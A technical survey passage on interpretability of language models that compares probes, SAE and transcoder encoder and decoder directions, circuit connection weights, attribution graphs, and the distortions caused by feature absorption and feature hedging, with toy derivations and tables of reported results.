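Probes can also control a model well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt requiring JSON and a user message requesting plain text. They used three kinds of direction to try to predict from the model's activations which instruction it would follow. The table gives the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) across layers for each kind.

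| Direction | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.92 |
| Difference of means multiplied by Σ⁻¹ | 0.97 |

The third direction is a filter of the form r ∝ Σ⁻¹d from earlier, where Σ is now the covariance within each outcome. It also separated the outcomes best at layer 12 on the four conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used for steering. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent responses to these conflicts. Adding the filter raised this to only 15.6%, but adding the average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

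The best detector therefore steered the model poorly, but the direction that steered it well was also made from probes. The steering comparison doesn't include the difference of means, so we can't tell whether it would have done better or worse than the averaged direction.

Averaging the four probes may help by cancelling the noise specific to each. If each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction and the rest is unrelated noise, their average has a cosine of about 0.76 with that direction. At a push strength of 5, the individual probes gave compliance of 11% to 26%, and the average gave 39.5%. However, a single probe trained on all the conflicts together steered less well than the average, even though the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Noise alone does not easily explain this difference. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that the conflicts with the largest differences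 in activation dominated the joint probe.

The 53.0% may also be somewhat too high. One conflict required the present tense, but the automatic check mainly tested whether past-tense verbs were absent. In one example, the steered model switched to the future tense, and the check counted this as following the system prompt.

### From supervised directions to SAE latents

The angles in the supervised comparisons are much larger than the angles between most SAE latents' encoder and decoder directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean absolute cosine between the difference of means and the probe was 0.069, while the average encoder–decoder cosine in most layers of Liu and Deng's Gemma SAEs is about 0.8. If only the component along d_i affects later layers, a push along an encoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 would have 80% of the decoder's effect, but a push along a probe with a cosine of 0.069 would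 have 7%. So a probe's failure to control the model is no reason to expect these encoder directions to fail as badly.

Probes and encoder directions also differ because of how they are trained. A probe can use anything that predicts its label, including superficial differences between prompts. An encoder direction is trained alongside thousands of other latents to help estimate how much of d_i to include in the reconstruction, which ties it more closely to what the activation contains. A decoder direction also differs from a difference-of-means vector, which may steer strongly because it combines several features that occur together.

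If a mismatch between encoder and decoder directions made latents harder to control, SAEs with better-aligned directions should steer better. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) offers some support for this. Adding a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M produced a cluster of latents whose two directions were closely aligned, and steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the latents, and Jedryszek and Crook credit this pruning for the gain. They also steered only latents for which they had a valid explanation, which included all 300 sampled from the unpenalised SAE but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one. If the other 115 had all failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%.

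How well a latent detects a feature does not reliably predict what its decoder direction will do. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents separately on how well they describe the input and how strongly they affect the output. Latents with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective. However, Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents in Gemma-2-9B that detected the topic tags of Stack Exchange posts and found that many also made the model write about those topics, even though they had not filtered the latents for effects on the output.

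Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why activations on ordinary text cannot establish whether a direction that detects a feature also controls the model. With such text, we can observe how the output changes only along directions in which the activations vary. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 in a group, so the differences between a group's activations span at most 10 dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside that span. Two models could therefore behave identically on every prompt in a group and still respond to the push in opposite ways.

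They then predicted the effect of ablating single latents in four model–SAE pairs. Among cases with a nonzero effect, predictions from the model's gradient had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions from a linear regression of the output on the activation's dot product with d_j had the right sign only 17% to 35% of the time. The regression's rate may be below 50% partly because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change when a latent fires only earlier in the prompt.

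These results concern edits along decoder directions. For small pushes, the same gradients could be used to compare encoder and decoder directions, by taking their dot products with both directions scaled to equal length. Repeating this for outputs that depend on neighbouring features would measure the spill-over.

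## Do the encoders of later dictionaries describe what the model reads?

Some transcoder encoders describe what the model reads, but there is little reason to expect this of SAE encoders. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and in late layers many of its encoder directions closely match the directions that individual MLP neurons read. An SAE learns only to reconstruct the activation. This difference matters in circuit analysis, where researchers trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. They usually measure a connection by the dot product of the upstream latent's decoder direction and the downstream latent's encoder direction, which treats that encoder direction as if the model read along it.

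### How researchers calculate connections

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trace connections between transcoders for different MLP layers. Latent j in a later transcoder takes the dot product of its encoder direction e_j with the residual stream. An earlier transcoder approximates what its MLP added to the stream as a sum of vectors z_i d_i, so latent i in that transcoder contributes

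z_i (d_i·e_j)

to the input of latent j. The activation z_i depends on the text, but the connection weight d_i·e_j is the same on every input.

If an attention head carries the information from another token, its value and output weights first transform d_i, and the head's attention to that token scales the result. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed, so their circuits leave out what the heads read through their query and key weights.

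In the first section, a component's input was a sum of terms z_i (r·d_i), where r is the component's read direction. The formula above has e_j in place of r. It is correct for latent j, but it describes the model only if e_j is close to a direction that the layer reads.

Correctly predicting what a latent detects doesn't show that its encoder describes what the model reads. In one case study, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a latent in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small without looking at any of the text that activates it. They inferred from the connections that it fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and its top examples confirmed this. But a latent's encoder determines when it fires, so a latent could pass this test even if no part of the model reads its encoder direction.

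### What SAE and transcoder training reward

Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward directions for being used by later layers. A transcoder for the next MLP is trained to reproduce that MLP's output, so representing a feature that doesn't affect the output doesn't reduce its error. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* because SAEs break down representations rather than computations.

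In the coloured-shapes example from the first section, blue squares are at (1, 1), blue circles are at (1, −1), and red objects have −1 as their first coordinate. Suppose the MLP has one neuron, which computes ReLU(r·x) with r = (1, 0) and writes the vector w for blue objects. An SAE with four latents gives each kind of object its own diagonal direction, but a transcoder can reproduce the MLP's output exactly with a single latent whose encoder is the neuron's read direction, (1, 0), and whose decoder is w.

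However, the transcoder could do equally well with two latents that both write w, one for blue squares and one for blue circles, since the error is still zero and only one latent fires on each blue object. Their encoders point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each has a cosine of 0.71 with r. A transcoder's encoder therefore has to pick up what the layer responds to in the training data, but it can do so along directions that the layer doesn't read.

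The two solutions respond differently to small changes in the input. Moving a blue square slightly along the shape axis changes the output of the two-latent transcoder but not that of the MLP. This means they have different Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives of each output with respect to each input). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the model's.

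Researchers can also include the MLP in SAE training. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, with an extra loss term that favours sparse connections between them. Each output latent then depends on only a few input latents. These connections run from the input SAE's decoder through the MLP to the output SAE's encoder, so the extra term doesn't directly push the input SAE's encoder towards what the MLP reads.

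### Comparing transcoder encoders with neuron weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared encoder directions directly with the model's input weights. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which use gated MLPs. A gated neuron has two read directions, g and u, and computes σ(g·x)(u·x). When g·x is large and positive, σ(g·x) is close to g·x, so the neuron's activation is approximately

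(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((u + g)·x)² − ((u − g)·x)²]

Large positive activations therefore come from inputs along u + g, and large negative ones from inputs along u − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two vectors as the neuron's effective encoders. They say a transcoder latent matches a neuron if the latent's encoder has a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's effective encoder, and its decoder has a cosine above the same threshold with the neuron's output weights.

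In late layers, latents that match neurons account for over half of all latent activity. Across Gemma models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, their share of the late-layer dictionary rises from 5.9% to 37.1%, and their share of activity from 57.9% to 82.8%. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, their share of activity is close to zero.

This is the most direct evidence that a dictionary's encoder can approximate what the model reads, but the match is with u + g, a combination of two read directions. If g and u are orthogonal and equally long, even an encoder that matched u + g perfectly would have a cosine of only 0.71 with each of them.

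The remaining latents are much less informative about the MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The latents that matched neurons gave almost the same cosine by themselves, while the others gave about 0.05. At a cosine of 0.3, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9% of the squared size of the MLP's, even with the best scaling. Sparsity explains some of the shortfall, because keeping only the MLP's most active neurons doesn't give a dramatically better match in late layers.

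Many of the remaining encoder directions partly reflect their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders and found that encoders matching no neuron still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their initial directions, compared with close to zero for encoders that matched a neuron. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved well away from their starting directions, so the problem depends on the training method.

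Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized some encoders along neuron directions instead of random ones. After training, 92% of latents had an encoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization. Both initializations led to the same loss, so the loss does little to determine which way most encoders point.

Some transcoder latents may still represent something that no single neuron does. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder latent chosen for a phrase had that phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, compared with close to 0% for neurons. The MLP may respond to such phrases through many neurons at once, or the transcoder may have learned a pattern that the MLP doesn't treat as a unit.

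These comparisons cover only transcoders and MLP neurons. They don't show how closely the encoders of residual-stream SAEs match neuron weights, or how closely any encoder matches the query and key weights of attention heads.

### Why a large connection weight can be mere interference

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent has one encoder and a separate decoder for every later MLP output it helps to predict. The connection weight between two latents is the dot product of the downstream latent's encoder with the sum of the upstream latent's decoders for the layers in between.

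Many large connection weights have no effect on real text. Latents far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, so the directions of unrelated latents inevitably overlap. If 10 million decoder directions were random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest dot product with a given unit encoder would be about 0.08, five times the typical value.

In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a latent that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest weights led to seemingly unrelated latents. They also checked a sample of 1,000 latents on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined pairs of latents that never fired together.

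Their correction takes into account how often two latents fire together. For source latent i and target latent j, with V_ij as the connection weight, the corrected weight is

V_ij × E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j]

where E is the average over many tokens. This removes connections between latents that never fire together, and the remaining ones are easier to interpret. But a tiny connection weight can score highly if both latents are often active together. An important inhibitory connection can also disappear, because the target is silent whenever the source suppresses it.

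Interference also occurs in the model's own weights. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer without normalisation, in which each input token has a fixed direct effect on the score of each output token. For the token "IN", the largest such effect promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. The read direction here is a row of the model's unembedding, not an encoder direction. A large r·d_i can therefore be useless to the model even when r is a real read direction.

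The researchers then expanded the whole model into about 331 million connection weights between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. Removing the 70% with the smallest estimated effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. A weight's size poorly predicted its usefulness, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes.

### What interventions can confirm

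Ameisen and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show how active latents contribute to one another and to the output on a particular prompt. They test these graphs by changing latents' contributions in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, reversing the contributions of latents for numbers ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing the contributions of latents for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6. Like ablation, these tests show only that the model responds to what the latents write.

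Tests of connections between latents are partly circular, because the downstream latent's activation is computed with its own encoder. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second latent changed when the first was ablated. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm direct connections when attention patterns are fixed.

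Indirect effects are more informative because, if latent A affects latent C through latent B, the original model's own MLP layers have to pass the change on. To test this more broadly, the researchers applied the same perturbations to the original model and to the replacement built from transcoder latents. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

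Some of those perturbations were along encoder directions, but the test measured how closely the two models' responses agreed, not whether the original model responds more to a latent's encoder direction than to its decoder direction.

### The feature-flow study

Researchers sometimes use a simpler shortcut, which matches latents in different layers by the cosine between their decoder directions. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested this shortcut using triples of SAE latents:

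- a state latent, s, in the residual stream before a layer
- an update latent, u, in that layer's MLP output
- a target latent, t, in the residual stream after the layer

They looked for triples in which t was more active when s and u occurred together than their separate associations with t would suggest. Then they subtracted u's contribution, z_u d_u, from the MLP output at positions where s and u were both active, and encoded the resulting residual stream again. They counted an effect as strong if the average activation of t changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

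| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples found after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 (highest-ranked) |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both decoder cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both decoder cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

One decoder cosine compares the target with the state latent, and the other compares it with the update latent. In Pythia, 70.2% of the 3,211 triples with an update–target cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with about 14% of the others. But so few triples had a cosine this high that using it as a shortcut missed most of the strong effects. The shortcut worked better in Gemma, where the 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong effects found. The Gemma result is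 less complete, though, because Droste and colleagues tested only the highest-ranked triples.

The study compares decoder directions with other decoder directions, so its result counts against that shortcut. It doesn't show that the model reads along encoder directions. The ablation changes the MLP output and measures the residual stream immediately afterwards, so no later part of the model acts in between. It changes the target latent's input by

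−z_u (d_u·e_t)

and the only complication is competition between latents for the SAE's limited places. The test therefore measures a decoder-to-encoder connection by construction. Calculating d_u·e_t would have predicted most of the effects, even if no later layer ever used the target latent's direction.

The threshold of two standard deviations for a strong effect may also be lower than it sounds. Each Pythia SAE activates 100 of its 33,024 latents per token, so an average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens. If such a latent always fires at the same strength, and the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, two standard deviations are only about 11% of that strength. A modest overlap between d_u and e_t could therefore be enough to reach the threshold.

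The ablation also doesn't show that the state and update latents are both necessary, because Droste and colleagues removed u only where s was active and didn't compare the effect where s was inactive. In a smaller experiment, they removed state latents and measured the effect on update latents, which was strong for 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. The change had to pass through the layer's own attention and MLP, so this experiment does show that the layer responds to what the state latents write.

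### When a better account of the SAE is a worse account of the model

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs that connect SAEs at successive layers. The connection weight is e_j·(J d_i), where d_i is the upstream feature's decoder direction, J is the Jacobian of the layer in between, and e_j is the downstream feature's encoder direction. J comes from the model and already includes the layer's response to d_i. The downstream encoder only measures that response, so the calculation doesn't assume that the layer reads along e_j.

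In a TopK SAE, a small change can push one latent out of the top k and bring another in. Removing one upstream latent changed which downstream latents were active in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Standard graphs leave out these switches because they hold the set of active latents fixed. Li corrected the graphs by adding the predicted change to every latent's score and choosing the top k again. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median relative error in the predicted latent activations from 0.739 to 0.121.

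Li then put the predicted activations back into the model and compared the effect on subject–verb agreement with that of the original intervention. The errors are in logits and are averaged over 4,893 interventions.

| Prediction | Average error in the output change |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Corrected graph | 0.285 |

The corrected graph described the SAE much better but predicted the model's output worse. When latents enter and leave the top k, their decoder directions add up to a larger change than the model's activation undergoes. Normally, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the old error. The result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, so it may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a latent can switch on more because of the SAE's selection rule than because of a change in the model.

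SAEs trained on the same model can also give different graphs. Li matched latents one-to-one between SAEs trained with different random seeds, and the matches recovered only 22% of a graph's squared size. Sparse combinations of latents recovered 57%. Since the model is the same, the directions of individual latents cannot all be its read directions.

Li also predicted the effects of an intervention across two layers. When Li converted the change into latents at the middle layer and decoded it again, the relative error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the corrected one. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. Following the change through the residual stream without the conversion to latents gave an error of 0.053. The next layer therefore responded to much that the middle SAE's predicted latents left out.

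## How does feature absorption distort the two directions?

In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent already adds the general feature's direction to the reconstruction. This distorts the general latent's encoder direction and the specific latent's decoder direction, so neither type of direction is always undistorted.

### The latent that misses "short"

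In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found feature absorption while checking whether SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have a latent for each first letter. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word, then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe.

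In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though a probe for S detects the letter and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction to the residual stream.

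To see whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active latent on "short" and measured the logit of S minus the average logit of the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they repeated the ablation after removing the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector. The vector's cosine with the probe is 0.12, so this removal leaves over 99% of its length. The layers that compute the first letter therefore respond to a small part of what latent 1085 writes and hardly at all to the rest. Like other ablations, this one doesn't show that they read exactly along the probe.

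The example is also evidence against the view that later layers read latent 6510 along its encoder direction. If the model detected the letter S only by reading along that direction and applying the latent's threshold, it would miss the S in "short". A component that read along the same direction with a lower threshold might still detect it, because a latent can be off while its encoder's dot product with the activation is positive.

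### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues then looked for tokens where the probe correctly identified the letter but all of the letter's main latents were off. They counted a token as absorption if ablating one other latent had an effect at least 1.0 logit larger than ablating any other, and that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of these tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

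Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and ones trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents share its direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers.

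*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, replaces the ablation with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. The calculation works at every layer, but unlike the ablation, it doesn't test whether later layers use the contribution.

Absorption scores vary a lot between models and layers. For ordinary TopK SAEs, *AbsTopK* (2025) reports scores of 0.24 at layer 12 and 0.32 at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.53 at layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

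### Why sparsity causes absorption

Suppose that f₁ is a general feature, such as "starts with S", and f₂ is a specific one, such as "is the word short", which occurs only together with f₁. Their directions are orthogonal and have length 1. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with no biases:

e₁ = f₁ − δf₂, d₁ = f₁

e₂ = f₂, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

The number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). With a ReLU, the latents behave as follows:

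| Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activity on f₁ + f₂ falls from 2 to 2 − δ. Any penalty on total activity therefore favours full absorption.

Part of this saving remains even if we scale d₂ to length 1. Latent 2 then has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, so the total becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a trained SAE learned this solution, with a single latent firing at 1.42 when both features were present. In a TopK SAE, full absorption instead frees one of the k places for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a toy SAE of this kind too.

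Absorption is often partial. When the general feature's strength varies, a fixed d₂ can't supply the right amount of f₁ every time, so latent 1 fires weakly to make up the difference. The specific feature may also sometimes occur without the general one. Latent 2 then wrongly writes δf₁, which adds an error of δ². If the two features occur together with probability p and the specific one occurs alone with probability q, the part of the loss that depends on δ is

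qδ² − λpδ

where λ is the sparsity penalty. The best δ is λp/(2q), up to a maximum of 1, so absorption grows with the penalty. The toy experiments show the same trend. With a specific feature that occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.61 when both features were present, but quadrupling the penalty turned it off completely.

### The effect on encoder–decoder cosines

For both latents, the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions is 1/√(1 + δ²), which is 0.71 at full absorption. Absorption distorts the encoder direction of latent 1, so the latent fails to detect the general feature when the specific feature is present, though it still writes the general feature correctly. In latent 2, the decoder direction is distorted instead, so the latent writes a mixture of the two features even though it detects the specific one correctly.

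The cosines also depend on the relative strength of the two features, because a small tilt in the encoder can turn off the general latent when the specific feature is strong. If the activation is f₁ + mf₂, the same solution works with δ/m in place of δ, and both cosines become 1/√(1 + (δ/m)²). Latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as the general latent, and with m = 5 both cosines are 0.98 even at full absorption.

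A general latent can have many exceptions, though. If it fails to fire for n specific features that never occur together, its cosine at full absorption is 1/√(1 + n/m²). With m = 5, 25 exceptions lower the cosine to 0.71, while each specific latent stays at 0.98. Absorption could therefore account for some of the low cosines in trained SAEs (see the second section), but a high cosine doesn't rule out absorption.

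### Ablation, steering and attribution

Absorption changes the SAE but not the model, so a later component with read direction r = f₁ receives an input of 1 from the general feature whether or not the specific feature is present. When both are present, the activation is f₁ + f₂, and the SAE attributes 1 − δ of that input to latent 1 and δ to latent 2, the latent for "short". At full absorption, it attributes the whole input to latent 2.

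The table shows how, at full absorption, interventions on f₁ + f₂ change the inputs of two components, one reading f₁ and the other f₂. It uses the vectors as defined above, without scaling them to equal length.

| Intervention | Reader of f₁ | Reader of f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate latent 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate latent 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Add d₁ | +1 | 0 |
| Add d₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Add e₁ | +1 | −1 |
| Add e₂ | 0 | +1 |

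Latent 1 isn't firing, so ablating it has no effect, which could suggest that the model doesn't use the general feature on this input. Ablating latent 2 removes both features, so the specific feature appears to matter for spelling when only the general one does. Experiments like Liu and Deng's would miss the first problem because they ablate each latent only where it fires most strongly.

In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter the model named by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and giving another letter's latent its usual activation. With the best SAEs, the edit often succeeded, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. We would expect this if the correct letter's latent were already off on some tokens, though the paper doesn't show that absorption was the cause.

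Absorption can also create false connections in circuit analysis. If an earlier latent writes f₂, its connection to latent 1 has weight f₂·e₁ = −δ. An attribution graph would show the word "short" inhibiting the feature "starts with S", although nothing in the model does this.

The spill-over test from the section on steering can also give the wrong answer. Pushing along e₁ lowers the input of the component that reads f₂, while pushing along d₁ leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example, this pattern meant that components read along dual vectors, which were the encoder directions, but here the first component reads exactly along d₁. The mistake is reversed for latent 2, where pushing along d₂ spills over but the second component reads exactly along e₂.

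Comparing the main effects of equal-length pushes avoids this mistake, but the gap can be small. A push along the latent's other direction has 71% of the effect of a push along the direction the component reads. With m = 5 this rises to 98%, and the two effects would be hard to tell apart in a real model.

### Finding absorption from the two directions

Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, but caution that it can have other causes. Pearce, in *All of Michael Pearce's Comments + Replies*, proposes comparing the inputs that score highest along each direction. The encoder direction would give a latent's "specific" meaning and the decoder direction its "broad" meaning, and a difference between the two sets of inputs would suggest absorption.

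In the example above, d₁·x is 1 on both "short" and other words starting with S, while e₁·x is 0 on "short". This remains true when m = 5, so comparing scores across inputs can reveal absorption that the cosine between the directions would hide. Scores along d₂ are high on "short" and lower but positive on other S words, which shows that d₂ includes the general feature.

Interference can produce the same kind of mismatch. An input that contains only an overlapping feature can score well above zero along a latent's decoder direction, even though the encoder should not fire. Distinguishing this from absorption requires independent evidence that the general feature is present, such as a probe or the model's own answer. In a reply to Pearce, chanind writes that absorption makes both the encoder and decoder directions mixtures of features, so comparing them doesn't directly recover the underlying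 features.

### Predicting when a family of features collapses

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for when an SAE should represent a family of features, such as fruits, by their shared direction. They model each member as v + αr_i, where v is the shared direction and the r_i are orthogonal to v and to each other. If k members are present, an SAE with a latent for each can rebuild the activation exactly at a sparsity cost of λk. An SAE with only a latent for v pays just λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

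λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

In this kind of absorption, the general latent remains and the specific latents disappear, whereas in the kind Chanin and colleagues describe, a specific latent takes over the general feature's direction. Their kind needs no minimum penalty when the hierarchy is perfect, because it leaves no reconstruction error.

The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. However, that check compared the losses of the same two strategies on simulated data, so it is weak evidence of what an SAE learns. SAEs trained on such data provide better evidence, and the predicted transition was about right in 12 of 16 settings.

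The evidence from a real model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on a public SAE for Pythia-160M, using families of nouns. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's threshold and how often its members shared a strongest latent, but found +0.41. They attribute this mostly to family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance.

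They then developed another measure, based on how much more closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction than its members' directions. On new families, its correlation with the threshold was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, controlling for family size. Random groupings of nouns did not reproduce these correlations. But with family size controlled, most of the remaining variation in the threshold comes from α², which measures how much a family's members differ. The shared direction of a more varied family might match decoder directions less well regardless of the sparsity penalty.

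Zhang and colleagues also added these directions to the residual stream at layer 6. The shared directions and the members' directions raised the family category's logit by the same median amount. Later layers therefore respond to both, and we can't tell from this experiment which is closer to a read direction.

### Remedies

Tying the encoder and decoder weights rules out the solution derived above, which requires e₁ and d₁ to differ. Tied weights prevented absorption in the original toy models, but *Broken Latents* reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still had similar problems. Its toy experiments suggest one reason is that tied latents also mix features when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

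Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They train nested dictionaries within a single SAE, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. If the smallest dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one, it rebuilds f₁ + f₂ as (1 − δ)f₁, so absorption adds δ² to its squared error. If it contains both latents, every dictionary can still reconstruct the input perfectly and the penalty disappears.

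The table compares a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. A BatchTopK SAE limits the average number of active latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. Both SAEs have 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active at a time.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
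| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a latent for female words in a 300-latent SAE fired on "Lily", but its counterpart in a 1,000-latent SAE did not. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily" and still kept a general latent that fired on the name. Shi and colleagues report that widening the SAEs in SAEBench from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every architecture except Matryoshka.

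Some newer designs also reduce absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports results competitive with Matryoshka SAEs. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty to encourage consistent latents across samples. It reports the lowest absorption among methods with high reconstruction quality, but that comparison excludes Matryoshka SAEs.

Small differences between these methods may not be meaningful. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that several SAEBench scores are too noisy to separate similar SAEs. The audit didn't cover the absorption score, so that score's noise level is unknown, but noise seems unlikely to explain a drop from 0.49 to 0.05.

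Synthetic data gives a more direct test because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs' decoders best matched the true features' directions, and their latents were best at firing when those features were present, despite poor reconstruction. But they still don't recover the features perfectly. *Broken Latents* shows that even an SAE with a single latent mixes specific features into the general one. This is a form of feature hedging, and it can also affect the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE.

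## How does feature hedging distort the two directions?

In feature hedging, an SAE that has no separate latent for a feature mixes part of that feature into the latents for correlated features, because this lowers the squared error. The mixing affects a latent's encoder and decoder directions in roughly the same way, so the two can agree closely while neither matches any feature of the model. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that hedging is normal in language-model SAEs, which almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, and that nearly every feature is correlated with others.

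### One latent for two features

Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal directions of length 1, that each feature has strength 1 when present, and that the SAE has only one latent. Assume for now that the latent fires with value 1 exactly when f₁ is present. The SAE can then produce only two outputs, b_dec when the latent is off and b_dec + d when it is on. The squared error is smallest when each output equals the average activation in its case, which gives

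b_dec = P(f₂ given not f₁) f₂

d = f₁ + [P(f₂ given f₁) − P(f₂ given not f₁)] f₂

The decoder direction contains no f₂ component only if f₂ is equally likely with and without f₁. The table compares this result with the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data, in which f₁ was present 25% of the time.

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ given not f₁) | Best d | Best b_dec | Trained encoder and decoder |
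|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ | 0.2 f₂ | Both clean |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ + 0.2 f₂ | 0 | Both contain f₂, at about a quarter of f₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ + 0.1 f₂ | 0.1 f₂ | Both contain f₂ if the sparsity penalty is weak |
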